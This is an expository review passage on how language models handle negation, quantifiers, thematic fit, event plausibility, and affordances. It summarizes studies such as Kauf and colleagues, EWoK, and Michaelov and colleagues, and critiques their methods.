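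Much of the drop in scores on the enlarged set probably comes from less predictable targets. The original target was the verb that most people gave, while the new one was whatever verb GPT-3 wrote, which may be one of dozens that fit. Shivagunde and colleagues asked two people to complete 100 sentences from each new set, and they supplied the target verb only 10% of the time. Their agreement with each other was 0.07, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Two versions of ALBERT-xxlarge ranked the target first slightly more often than the people supplied it. The lower scores therefore don't show that luck inflated the original ones.

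The enlarged sets are better for comparing models. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For the top two models, power rose from 0.26 on the original role set to 0.72 on the enlarged one. But a larger set doesn't guarantee high power, which was only 0.04 on the template sentences because the top two models were less than one percentage point apart.

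Shivagunde and colleagues also report that most models were more sensitive to negation on the new sets, meaning that their top word changed more often when "not" was added. They suggest that small samples may have skewed the earlier findings. BERT-large's sensitivity rose from 33.3% to 53.5% on the template sentences and to 40.3% on those generated by GPT-3. However, this measure doesn't require the new word to be correct. BERT-large's top word was "bird" after "A robin is a" and "robin" after "A robin is not a", which counts as sensitive even though "A robin is not a bird" and "A robin is not a robin" are both false.

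Their result therefore does not overturn Ettinger's 0%. A sample of 18 is small, but if BERT had a 15% chance of getting each item right, it would get all 18 wrong only about 5% of the time. The more serious limitation is that all 18 items have the same form, and BERT did much better on negated sentences of another form.

### "Few" and "most"

Like "not", the word "few" can reverse what a sentence implies without changing its topic. Urbach and Kutas recorded the N400 as people read that most or few postmen carry "mail" or "oil". "Mail" produced a smaller N400 than "oil" even after "few", although the difference was smaller than after "most". Michaelov and Bergen (*How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, 2020) ran the sentences through two recurrent networks, an older type of language model. Like the N400, surprisal was lower for typical words,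 but it did not differ reliably for those words between "most" and "few". "Often" and "rarely" gave the same result.

Michaelov and Bergen returned to "few" and "most" in 2022 with models of up to 175 billion parameters. They counted a model as correct if "mail" was more probable than "oil" after "Most postmen carry", and less probable after "Few postmen carry". Larger models did better with "most" but worse with "few", a decline with size that researchers call inverse scaling. *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2023) describes this test and disputes its conclusion.

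Gupta compared the same words after "Postmen carry", with no quantifier, and got almost identical curves. Larger models were more likely to prefer "mail" with or without a quantifier, so the test mainly measured knowledge of what postmen carry. The target answer was also strange, because although "Few postmen carry oil" may be true, a person who starts a sentence with "Few postmen carry" is unlikely to finish it with "mail" or "oil".

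Gupta's alternative keeps the word fixed and changes the quantifier. "Mail" should be less probable after "few postmen carry" than after "most postmen carry", and "oil" should be more probable. Larger models did better on this test, but the best score was only about 61%, where guessing would give 50%. He then compared each phrase with the same phrase without a quantifier. Larger models did better on "few" but worse on "most". The result for "most" is weak evidence of a problem, since "Postmen carry mail" is already a generalization, and it's unclear why adding "most" should make "mail" more likely.

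Newer models handle at least part of the meaning of quantifiers. *Vague quantification* compared people with two OpenAI models in six languages. The reasoning model o4-mini put "a few", "some", "many" and "most" in the same order as people, but GPT-4o did not. Neither model matched people on the typical quantity for each word. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such mismatches can have many causes, including poor estimates of number and the way the meaning of "many" changes with context.

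### Negation in models from 2026

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes 2023 work by Truong and colleagues, who tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six sets of negation problems. Larger models did no better than smaller ones or were less sensitive to negation, and only instruction tuning helped. The 2026 paper adds that models' accuracy can change greatly when a prefix such as "un-" replaces the word "not", even though the content is the same.

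Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) examined the written answers of recent models in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Larger versions of Gemma 3 did better, with repetition falling from 61% in the smallest of three sizes to 37% in the largest.

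These models handle negation much better than BERT did on the robin sentences. When they changed their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. The questions are also odd, and someone asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might reasonably assume it was a mistake and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues compare the models with published accounts of how people process negation, not with people's answers to these questions, so how often people would repeat the original answer is unknown.

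Misreading doesn't easily explain all the results, though. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, and when they tended to give that answer to negated questions in general. In the human accounts, knowing the original answer helps a person decide what to exclude, whereas strong support for the original answer makes a model more likely to repeat it.

Yoon and colleagues traced this inside Gemma 3. In the 12-billion-parameter version, one attention head gives weight to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". When the model changed its answer, negation cut that weight from 36.3% to 8.6%. When it repeated its answer, the weight fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. So the negation affected the model in both cases, but sometimes too weakly to displace "Madrid".

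Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *How Language Models Process Negation*, which studied Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models have components that process negation correctly, including some that represent a phrase like "not gas" by promoting liquids and solids. But attention in the late layers favors simple shortcuts, and switching off that attention made the answers much more accurate. Training can also strengthen a model's response to negation. Yoon and colleagues trained the same version of Gemma 3 to make a larger correction when its original answer was more confident. On factual questions like those in the training set, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97%. On five other sets of questions it rose from 47% to 85%, with little loss of accuracy on questions without "not".

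## Can language models tell plausible events from unlikely and impossible ones?

The plausibility of a sentence about an everyday event, such as "The actor won the award", depends on how well the participants fit together, including whether an award is something an actor would win. *Uncovering Autoregressive LLM Knowledge of Thematic Fit in Event Representation* (Alshemali, Bauer and Marton, 2024) describes thematic fit as the compatibility between a verb, a noun and the role that the noun plays. For example, "knife" fits "cut" well as the instrument but badly as the person doing the cutting.

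Psycholinguists measure thematic fit by asking people for ratings, and computational linguists estimated it from text long before BERT. A typical program searches grammatically analyzed sentences for the nouns that most often fill a role, such as "thief" and "suspect" as objects of "arrest". It averages those nouns' word vectors into a prototype, then scores the fit of any other noun by the cosine between its vector and the prototype.

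But people's expectations depend on the doer as well as the verb. For example, they expect a mechanic to check brakes and a journalist to check spelling. The Structured Distributional Model (SDM), which Chersoni and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes the other participants into account. *Did the Cat Drink the Coffee?* (Pedinotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2021) compared SDM with transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT and GPT-2.

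SDM relies on an event graph, a network of words linked by grammatical relations, such as "dress" as the object of "sew". A link has more weight when its two words are more strongly associated in that relation. Pedinotti and colleagues built the graph from Wikipedia, the British National Corpus and a large collection of web pages.

To score "dress" in "The tailor sewed the dress", SDM first adds the vectors of "tailor" and "sew" to get a context vector, c. It then looks up the objects that the graph links most strongly to those two words and averages their vectors to get a prototype, p. The score is the average of two cosines:

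fit(dress) = ½ [cos(dress, c) + cos(dress, p)]

With invented cosines of 0.5 and 0.7 for "dress" and 0.3 and 0.4 for "wound", the scores would be 0.6 and 0.35. People sew wounds, so the verb alone would not make "wound" an unlikely object, but the objects linked to "tailor" move the prototype toward clothes.

### Typical and atypical participants

Pedinotti and colleagues used items from DTFit, a dataset that Vassallo and colleagues published in 2018. Each item pairs a typical participant with an atypical one, and people rated how common each event is from 1 (very atypical) to 7 (very typical). Each transformer's score for an event was the probability it assigned to the participant noun in a simple sentence. The nouns had to be in the models' vocabularies, which left only 31 of the 100 instrument items. The table shows the correlation between each system's ranking of the events and the human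 ranking.

| Role tested | Event | Typical / atypical | SDM | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doer | Someone mixes paint | painter / cook | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.64 | not tested |
| Thing acted on | A tailor sews something | dress / wound | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Instrument | A cook cleans fish | knife / sponge | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Time | A cat chases a bird | hunting / marriage | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
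| Place | A sailor mops a deck | boat / theatre | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The transformers did about as well as SDM, and their advantage was statistically significant at the 5% level only for places. SDM was trained on much less text, but it was given the grammatical roles, which the transformers had to infer. When Pedinotti and colleagues prevented the transformers from using the rest of the sentence, the correlations fell to about 0.1 or less, so the results don't simply reflect how common the nouns are.

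The systems also performed similarly on pairs. RoBERTa-large gave the typical doer the higher score in 89% of pairs and the typical thing acted on in 91%, the same as SDM. BERT-base was the weakest, at 77% and 85%.

Many of BERT-base's errors involved objects that often go with the verb but not with the doer. It gave a higher probability to a mason mixing soup than to one mixing cement, and to a blacksmith pouring wine than to one pouring metal. The cat in the paper's title is a doubtful example, because the reported log-probabilities are −2.89 for "milk" and −3.65 for "coffee", which would make "milk" the more likely drink.

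Pedinotti and colleagues then made four further tests to find out what caused such errors:

- **Common phrases.** In 31 pairs, they replaced the atypical noun with one that often follows the verb, as in "The truck hit the ball" against "The truck hit the car". BERT-base chose wrongly in 9 pairs and BERT-large in 6, mostly where the atypical event was not very strange, such as a soldier throwing a ball instead of a bomb. SDM got 14 wrong. When its graph has no object linked to the doer, it has to rely on the verb.
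- **Physical plausibility.** The models had to prefer odd but feasible events, such as a student climbing a ship, to unfeasible ones, such as a student climbing water. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 77% for the transformers and was about 65% for SDM.
- **Rare synonyms.** In 39 pairs, they replaced the typical noun with a rarer word of similar meaning. BERT-base then chose correctly in only 37% of pairs and BERT-large in 53%. For example, BERT considered it less likely that a terrorist released "the captive" than "the book".
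- **Word order.** They reworded the sentences as questions ("Which award did the actor win?") and as clefts ("It was the award that the actor won"). Questions made little difference to RoBERTa-large for most roles. With clefts, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.64 to 0.26 for things acted on and to −0.13 for doers.

In an ordinary sentence about what a guard used to open a door, RoBERTa's most likely word was "key", with a probability of 0.22. In the cleft version, its most likely words were "gun", "crowd" and "sword", and the probability of "key" was only 0.016. Pedinotti and colleagues conclude that the transformers depend on familiar patterns of wording and lack important parts of people's event knowledge.

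The synonym test is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A rare word has a low probability in almost any sentence, so "captive" can lose to "book" even in a model that strongly associates captives with being released. A fairer test would compare the probability of "captive" after "The terrorist released the" with its probability after a less suitable opening. The cleft result is stronger evidence because the nouns stayed the same. However, writers often use clefts to single out something unexpected, which may explain why "key" became less likely.

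### Impossible and unlikely swaps

Kauf and colleagues tested plausibility with three sets of sentences. The main set has 391 items, made by swapping the two participants in an event. In 128 of them, one participant is inanimate, and the swap usually makes the event impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"). In another 129, both participants are living beings, and the swap makes the event unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"). The other 134 are controls that are plausible either way, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback.

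They also used 395 DTFit pairs that differ in the thing acted on, such as an actor winning an award or a battle, and 38 role-swapped pairs from an earlier brain-imaging study, such as a cop arresting a criminal and a criminal arresting a cop. The table shows how often each system gave the plausible sentence the higher score.

| | Parameters | Impossible swaps | Unlikely swaps | DTFit | Brain-imaging set |
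|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 100% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| MPT | 30 billion | 97% | 84% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 93% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 95% | 74% | 88% | 84% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 98% | 78% | 91% | 79% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 95% | 77% | 86% | 89% |

On average, the models were 18 percentage points less accurate on unlikely swaps than on impossible ones, compared with a 5-point drop for people. MPT and RoBERTa did not differ reliably from people on the impossible swaps, but all five models were clearly worse than people on the unlikely ones.

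The human score on the impossible swaps is perfect partly because of how participants were selected. Kauf and colleagues recruited 966 people to rate the main set from 1 to 7 and kept 658. Besides checking location, English and attention, they kept only people whose ratings separated the possible and impossible sentences in this group by at least one point.

The filter probably doesn't explain the whole score, since people also reached 100% on the brain-imaging set, where Kauf and colleagues did not apply it. But it removed careless raters, which may also have raised the human score on the unlikely swaps. Each human score is an average of at least 18 ratings, so one person's mistake has little effect.

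The missing 5% on the unlikely swaps comes from seven pairs in which people's average rating favored the sentence labeled implausible. In such cases the label may be wrong, rather than people's judgment. For instance, people found it slightly more plausible that a dentist assisted an orderly than that an orderly assisted a dentist.

Kauf and colleagues compared the language models with SDM and three other simpler systems. The prototype model, an older thematic-fit model, uses only a prototype of the thing acted on. The association model adds up how strongly the verb is associated with its subject and its object. The third is a small recurrent network trained on a million words. On the impossible swaps, SDM scored 90%, the recurrent network 80%, the prototype model 73% and the association model 66%. On the unlikely swaps, the prototype model scored 62% and the others did no better than guessing.

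Even simple statistics about which nouns go with which verbs can detect many of the impossible swaps. Detecting the unlikely swaps requires more specific knowledge, because both nannies and boys can tutor.

Accuracy on the unlikely swaps rose steadily with model size across seven left-to-right models, from a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters to MPT with 30 billion. Even the smallest model did well on the impossible swaps.

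### Animacy, word frequency and unclear cases

The impossible and unlikely swaps differ in more than whether the event could happen. An impossible swap usually gives a lifeless thing a role that only a living being can fill, while an unlikely swap never does. The sentences about two living beings also contained slightly rarer words. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the two versions of a sentence differed by 0.78 on average for the impossible swaps and 0.38 for the unlikely ones.

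The other two sets help separate these factors. The DTFit pairs always describe a living doer acting on a lifeless thing, and their words are more common than those in the impossible swaps. If models only needed a lifeless participant and familiar words, they should do as well on DTFit as on the impossible swaps. They averaged 89% on DTFit, compared with 96% on the impossible swaps and 78% on the unlikely ones.

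In the brain-imaging set, both participants are living beings, but the words are common and the ratings differ clearly, by 0.76 on average. The models averaged 85%, so they still had trouble with unlikely events that people find easy to judge. But the set has only 38 pairs, so each one changes the score by 2.6 points, and neither MPT nor BERT differed from people by a statistically reliable amount.

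Kauf and colleagues conclude that animacy and word frequency contribute to the gap but don't fully explain it. The DTFit comparison is imperfect because the sentences in each pair differ in one word, not in word order. All five models scored a policeman hitting a ball higher than one hitting a demonstrator, and a child drinking beer higher than one drinking Coke. These errors resemble the common-phrase errors that Pedinotti and colleagues found in BERT. Such errors could lower a model's DTFit score even if it had no particular difficulty with unlikely events.

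One explanation is that models learn selectional restrictions, the general requirements a verb places on its participants, such as that a buyer must be a living being. Kauf and colleagues also suggest that roles may be harder to identify when both participants could act, and that unusual events are overrepresented in texts relative to how often they happen. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) notes that Kauf and colleagues found lower probabilities overall for impossible sentences than for merely implausible ones. But they were comparing sentences about different events.

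### How much depends on the wording?

Plausibility accounted for only a small part of the models' sentence scores. In the regression that adjusted for word frequency and length, making an event unlikely lowered human ratings by 0.38 and the models' scores by an average of 0.07, on scales from 0 to 1. Making it impossible lowered human ratings by a further 0.37 and the models' scores by a further 0.13.

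When a model gave a sentence such as "The nanny tutored the boy" a high score compared with other sentences, it usually gave the reversed version a high score too. The correlation between the two versions' scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 across the models and the two types of swap. For people, the correlation was −0.29 for impossible swaps and not reliably different from zero for unlikely ones.

Kauf and colleagues then tested whether the scores stay similar when a sentence is reworded. Human ratings of active and passive versions, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop was bought by the teacher", had a correlation of 0.96, while the models' correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. For sentences with similar meanings but different words, such as "The instructor purchased the computer", the human correlation was 0.90, while the models' ranged from 0.27 for BERT to 0.56 for MPT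 and RoBERTa.

Kauf and colleagues take this as evidence that models generalize well across grammar but less well across synonyms. However, the correlations are a poor measure of event knowledge because word frequency affects both correlations. An active sentence and its passive share their main words, which alone could make their scores similar. BERT's scores for the plausible and implausible versions of the unlikely swaps had a correlation of 0.95, even though the two versions differ in meaning. Replacing words with synonyms can change the scores even if a model treats the event in the same way.

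Accuracy on passive pairs is better evidence because both sentences in a pair contain the same words. The models were about as accurate on these pairs as on active ones, which suggests that they were not just relying on which noun came first. A similar test for synonyms would check whether a model that scores "The teacher bought the laptop" higher than "The laptop bought the teacher" also scores "The instructor purchased the computer" higher than "The computer purchased the instructor."

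### Which pairs did the models get wrong?

More of the five models chose correctly when people saw a clearer difference between the two sentences, so some mistakes reflect real ambiguity. In 19 of the swapped pairs, at most two models preferred the sentence labeled plausible. In four of these pairs, including the one about the dentist and the orderly, people also rated the other sentence as more plausible on average.

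Other errors are harder to explain. Only one model rated a craftsman teaching a trainee as more likely than the reverse, and only two did so for a principal scolding a child. People's ratings for the two versions differed by 0.54 and 0.61. All but one model failed on a lion chasing a tour guide, possibly because of the unusual spelling "tour-guide". Rare words such as "milliner" may explain a few more errors, but Kauf and colleagues conclude that these explanations do not account for the whole gap.

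### Looking inside the models

A model might represent plausibility internally even when its sentence scores don't reflect it well. Language models process text in layers, each of which represents the sentence as a list of numbers. Kauf and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell plausible from implausible sentences using these numbers. They kept the plausible and implausible versions of each item together in either the training or the test data, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing the item.

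For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the human ratings. The table gives approximate accuracy for the last third of each model's layers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Human ratings | Models' late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible swaps | Impossible swaps | 98% | No reliable difference from ratings |
| Unlikely swaps | Unlikely swaps | 84% | 72–79% |
| Impossible swaps | Unlikely swaps | 73% | 56–65% |
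| Unlikely swaps | Impossible swaps | 98% | 67–83% |
| Active sentences | Passive sentences | 91% | 53–79% |

Probes could therefore detect impossible events easily, but a probe trained to do this detected unlikely events poorly. Kauf and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent violations of selectional restrictions in a distinct way. Part of the drop has a simpler cause, since the classifier trained on human ratings also fell to 73%. A cutoff that separates "The teacher bought the laptop" from its reverse can be too low to catch a mildly implausible event.

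In the early layers, probes trained on active sentences scored well below 50% on passive ones, so they were systematically wrong. They had probably learned to classify a sentence as plausible if it began with a living being. That works for "The teacher bought the laptop" but fails for "The laptop was bought by the teacher". Probes trained on both forms did about as well as probes trained and tested on one, so the later layers also contain information about plausibility that does not depend on whether the sentence is active or passive.

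A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it to predict words. Kauf and colleagues got similar results when they trained probes to sort sentences into three groups based on the ratings (impossible, unlikely and plausible). *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) also compares models' internal representations with human ratings of how probable events are, and concludes that the representations reflect those ratings.

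### Newer models and added context

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, repeated the tests with three models of 7 billion parameters each. These are the results for the base models:

| | Impossible swaps | Unlikely swaps | DTFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 95% | 82% | 91% |
| Falcon | 97% | 79% | 92% |
| MPT | 93% | 71% | 93% |

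The gap between impossible and unlikely events remained. But Mistral nearly matched the 84% that the older MPT model reached with 30 billion parameters, so size is not the only factor. These figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable. The test is also harder to run on many newer models, because companies increasingly restrict access to their log-probabilities.

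Kauf, Lenci and colleagues also tested whether context can make a strange event plausible. For example, "The girl had a little beak" is odd after a sentence about a cute child but sensible after one about a girl who dressed up as a canary for Halloween. In 97% to 99% of the 100 items, the base models gave the key word, such as "beak", a higher probability after the context that made the sentence sensible than after the other one.

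When the researchers scored the whole target sentence, the figure fell to between 76% and 79%. The sentence goes on to mention a bright yellow tail, and after "beak", a model can predict more bird parts with or without an earlier mention of a costume. These later words can hide a difference that was clear at "beak", so a sentence score can underestimate how well a model has used the context, even when both versions of the sentence are identical.

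### Elements of World Knowledge

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, by Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), presents a broader test in which context is central. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. One target sentence says the piano is to the right of Ali, and the other says it is to the left. If Ali turns left, the piano ends up on the right.

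A model has to give each target a higher probability after the matching context than after the other one:

P(target 1 | context 1) > P(target 1 | context 2)

P(target 2 | context 2) > P(target 2 | context 1)

It gets half a point for each, so guessing would score 50%. Because the model compares each target only with itself, it gets no advantage if the target uses common words or appeared often in training. This avoids the main problem with the rare-synonym test.

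The set contains 4,374 items from 11 areas of knowledge. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters and asked 1,262 people to rate how much sense each combination made. People scored 95%. The best model, an instruction-tuned version of Falcon with 40 billion parameters, scored 80%. GPT-2 XL scored 66%, and the largest version of Llama 3, released in 2024, scored 78%. The table shows five of the areas.

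| Area | What the item tests | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being polite means showing respect | 85.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Material dynamics | People fold fabric and pour liquid | 81.6% | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| Physical dynamics | A rolling object rotates | 70.6% | 92.0% | 83.3% |
| Agent properties | Liking one thing less means preferring the other | 68.3% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
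| Spatial relations | If A is left of B, then B is right of A | 61.5% | 74.9% | 95.8% |

The models did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations. People did almost as well on spatial relations as on social interactions. Phi-1.5, a small model trained largely on text written by other models, beat people on physical dynamics, but that area has the fewest items, at 75.

Wording still affected the models' accuracy. Ivanova and colleagues built the items from templates and filled them five times with different names, objects and places, which should not change the answers. Accuracy varied across the five versions by about 7 percentage points for Phi-1.5 and Phi-2, but by less than 2 points for people. Models also did worse on longer items and, once the researchers accounted for the area of knowledge, on items with rarer words.

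The researchers also tested a simple method that adds up the word vectors in each sentence. It scored only 39%, partly because it ignores word order and so cannot distinguish two contexts that contain the same words. The language models tended to do better in the same areas and versions as this method, but people did not. The models were therefore probably using some word association, although the differences between areas remained after the researchers adjusted for the length, word frequency and design of the items.

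Human ratings were not always right either. If a bakery is north of Chao and Chao turns around, the bakery is still north of Chao, but participants often accepted that it was now south. In other items, the intended answer did not fit the chosen object. For example, a template about not being able to see something in a container works less well when the object is a large cooler and the container is a car with windows.

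Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, used EWoK to study when models acquire such knowledge. They tested expressions such as "let alone". Someone who says "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift. The models learned the grammar of these expressions early in training, at about the same time as the grammar tested by BLiMP. They learned the meaning much later, in a pattern that more closely resembled their progress on EWoK.

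Early in training, the models, especially the weaker ones, often relied on what is typical in the world instead of what the expression meant. If a sentence implied that a tiny rock was harder to lift than a huge one, they could still favor the huge one as harder to lift. Several models with fewer than 400 million parameters eventually learned the meanings, but models trained on only about as much text as a person encounters failed every test of meaning.

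## Do the probabilities track what is possible, or what is typical and related?

"The teacher bought the laptop" describes an event that is both possible and typical. A model that gives this sentence a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher" may be distinguishing possible events from impossible ones, or only typical events from atypical ones. Relatedness often coincides with both, because words for typical events tend to be closely associated with their context. In "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor", for example, the word "doctor" is possible, typical and related to both "cure" and "disease".

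Popular tests of common sense share this weakness. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* gives an example from HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses what happens next in a short scene. A woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the right answer, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In one wrong answer, she gets into a bathtub with the dog, which is unusual but possible. None of the wrong answers describes an impossible event, such as the bucket chasing the woman and the dog, so a model can do well by picking the most typical event.

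The gap that Kauf and colleagues found between impossible and unlikely swaps doesn't settle the question either. The right answer in both sets was a plausible event, so no pair compared an odd but possible event with an impossible version of it.

### Crossing possibility with relatedness

For *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio, Zhang and Bergen took English sentences from an N400 experiment by Vega-Mendoza and colleagues. Each sentence has five versions that differ only in the last word. These are the endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

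| Last word | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

The four atypical words cover every combination of possibility and relatedness, so a researcher can vary either factor while holding the other fixed. The design has no typical but unrelated word.

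A model passes a comparison if it gives the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one, or the typical sentence a higher probability than the atypical one. The score covers the whole sentence, including the full stop. Without the full stop, a model could treat "brake" in "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" as the beginning of "brake inspector".

Each English comparison used 154 pairs and each Mandarin comparison used 57, although the published scores are consistent with 155 and 58. The Mandarin sentences came from an experiment by Chow and Phillips. Michaelov and colleagues report 35 base models, but their results list 40, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. The models include versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. The table gives averages over all 40 models for English and over the 25 models trained on Mandarin for Mandarin, and uses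 the cure sentence to represent each condition.

| Should be more probable | Compared with | English, average | English, range | Mandarin, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 99% | 95–100% | 92% |
| doctor | medication | 93% | 86–98% | 81% |
| doctor | guest | 98% | 94–100% | not tested |
| doctor | patient | 83% | 70–90% | not tested |
| patient | stamp | 95% | 87–99% | not tested |
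| guest | stamp | 78% | 68–85% | 55% |
| patient | medication | 75% | 69–79% | not tested |
| guest | medication | 32% | 17–43% | 34% |

In the last row, the possible word is unrelated and the impossible one is related. In the parking-ticket item, for example, the one who gave the ticket is either an explorer or a brake. No English model gave the possible sentence the higher probability in as many as half of the pairs. The best, a version of BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters, did so in 42.6% of pairs, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters did so in 16.8%.

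The average is well below chance, so indecision alone does not explain it. A model would score close to zero if it used only relatedness and close to 100% if it used only possibility. In the English averages, the models preferred the possible word in about 76% of pairs when relatedness was equal, which is odds of 3.2 to 1. The odds rose to about 21 to 1 when only the possible word was related, and fell to about 1 to 2 when only the impossible word was related. This suggests that relatedness multiplied or divided the odds by nearly 7, while possibility alone gave odds of about 3 to 1.

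These two numbers depend on the materials, since a different choice of words would make the difference in relatedness larger or smaller. They still show that the difference between a guest and a stamp affects the models' probabilities, but in these sentences relatedness affects them more.

In Mandarin, possibility had hardly any effect. The Mandarin sentences vary the verb instead of the last noun, so in one example a student solves, hangs, baffles or restrains a math problem. The models preferred possible verbs like "hung" to impossible ones like "restrained" in only 55% of pairs. The related but impossible verb, "baffled", would be correct if the student and the problem swapped roles. The hardest Mandarin comparison therefore partly tests who does what to whom, which language models already handled poorly in the role-reversal sentences.

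### Relatedness, typicality and word frequency

The five labels are coarse. "Patient" and "guest" are both atypical, but a patient might be a more plausible discoverer of a cure, and one word may simply be more common. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues had published numerical values for relatedness, from latent semantic analysis, and plausibility ratings from people. Michaelov and colleagues used these, along with word frequency, to predict whether a model would choose correctly on each English pair:

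log-odds of a correct choice = b₀ + b₁ · relatedness of the possible word + b₂ · relatedness of the impossible word + …

The remaining terms do the same for typicality and frequency, with adjustments for individual models and sentence contexts. The researchers then removed one predictor at a time and measured how much worse the regression fit. A larger χ² means that removing the predictor worsened the fit more.

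| Predictor | For the possible word | For the impossible word |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | χ² = 176, raises accuracy | χ² = 198, lowers accuracy |
| Typicality | χ² = 129, raises accuracy | χ² = 127, lowers accuracy |
| Frequency | χ² = 394, raises accuracy | χ² = 303, lowers accuracy |

Relatedness and typicality each still mattered after the regression accounted for the other and for frequency, so the result for "guest" and "medication" isn't due only to poorly chosen words. But frequency had the largest χ² values, and Michaelov and colleagues call it a possible confound that needs further work. Comparing each word with itself in two contexts, as EWoK does, would remove most of this confound.

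### More parameters and more training

Larger models might eventually stop making this error. To test this, Michaelov and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They tested ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points each. These are the results for the largest:

| Comparison | Before training | After 2,000 steps | After all 143,000 steps |
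|---|---|---|---|
| doctor / medication | 43% | 76% | 92% |
| patient / medication | 42% | 68% | 74% |
| guest / stamp | 46% | 72% | 74% |
| guest / medication | 46% | 37% | 29% |

With training, this model came to assign a higher probability to the doctor than to the medication, but it got worse at assigning the higher probability to the guest. At the end of training, scores on the last comparison ranged from 25% to 38% across the ten model sizes, and the two best models had only 31 million and 70 million parameters.

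The comparisons with equal relatedness come closest to testing possibility alone. Final accuracy on them showed almost no improvement as model size increased 75-fold, from 160 million parameters to 12 billion. It stayed between 69% and 74% for "patient" against "medication", and between 72% and 78% for "guest" against "stamp".

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the problem may get worse with more training data, but the evidence is mixed. The Gemma 2 models scored far below the first Gemma models (17% and 18%, against 40% and 41%). But the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 did as well as the half-billion version, and the larger OLMo 2 model beat the smaller one. With about 155 pairs, differences of a few percentage points mean little. All of these models are also much weaker than the strongest models of 2026.

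### Are the impossible sentences really impossible?

All the impossible sentences in these sets contain animacy violations. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one kind of impossibility, and that readers can sometimes take such a sentence figuratively. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues wrote their sentences to avoid figurative readings, and raters judged the impossible versions clearly less plausible than the possible ones. Chow and Phillips reported no such check for the Mandarin sentences, though the pattern of results was similar.

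The sets are small, as the researchers point out, and people did not do the same task of choosing between pairs. Based on the human ratings, people would probably choose "guest" over "medication" far more often than the models did, but the ratings don't provide an accuracy to compare with the models' 32%.

### Drying your feet with your glasses

Some uses of objects are impossible even when a sentence does not confuse living and nonliving things. Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, tested whether people and word-vector methods can tell when an unfamiliar use would work. In one item, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with "clothes", "leaves" or "water". Leaves are an odd choice but would work as a pillow filling, whereas water would not.

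An affordance is something an object allows a person to do with it. Glenberg and Robertson argued that systems that learn only how words relate to other words cannot, even in principle, capture the meaning of new situations. Their participants found it "trivially easy" to tell objects that made an action possible from objects that did not, but latent semantic analysis did not separate them. It could not have, because Glenberg and Robertson had chosen the objects so that both kinds had equal scores in that analysis.

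Equal scores are useful for testing later models, since a model can't use relatedness to find the answer. *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, as well as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), on the 18 scenarios. In one scenario, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his "towel", "shirt" or "glasses". The table shows whether surprisal and people's ratings each differed reliably between the objects.

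| | Shirt against glasses (possible or not) | Towel against shirt (usual or not) |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3 | Yes | No |
| RoBERTa | No | Yes |
| BERT | No | No |

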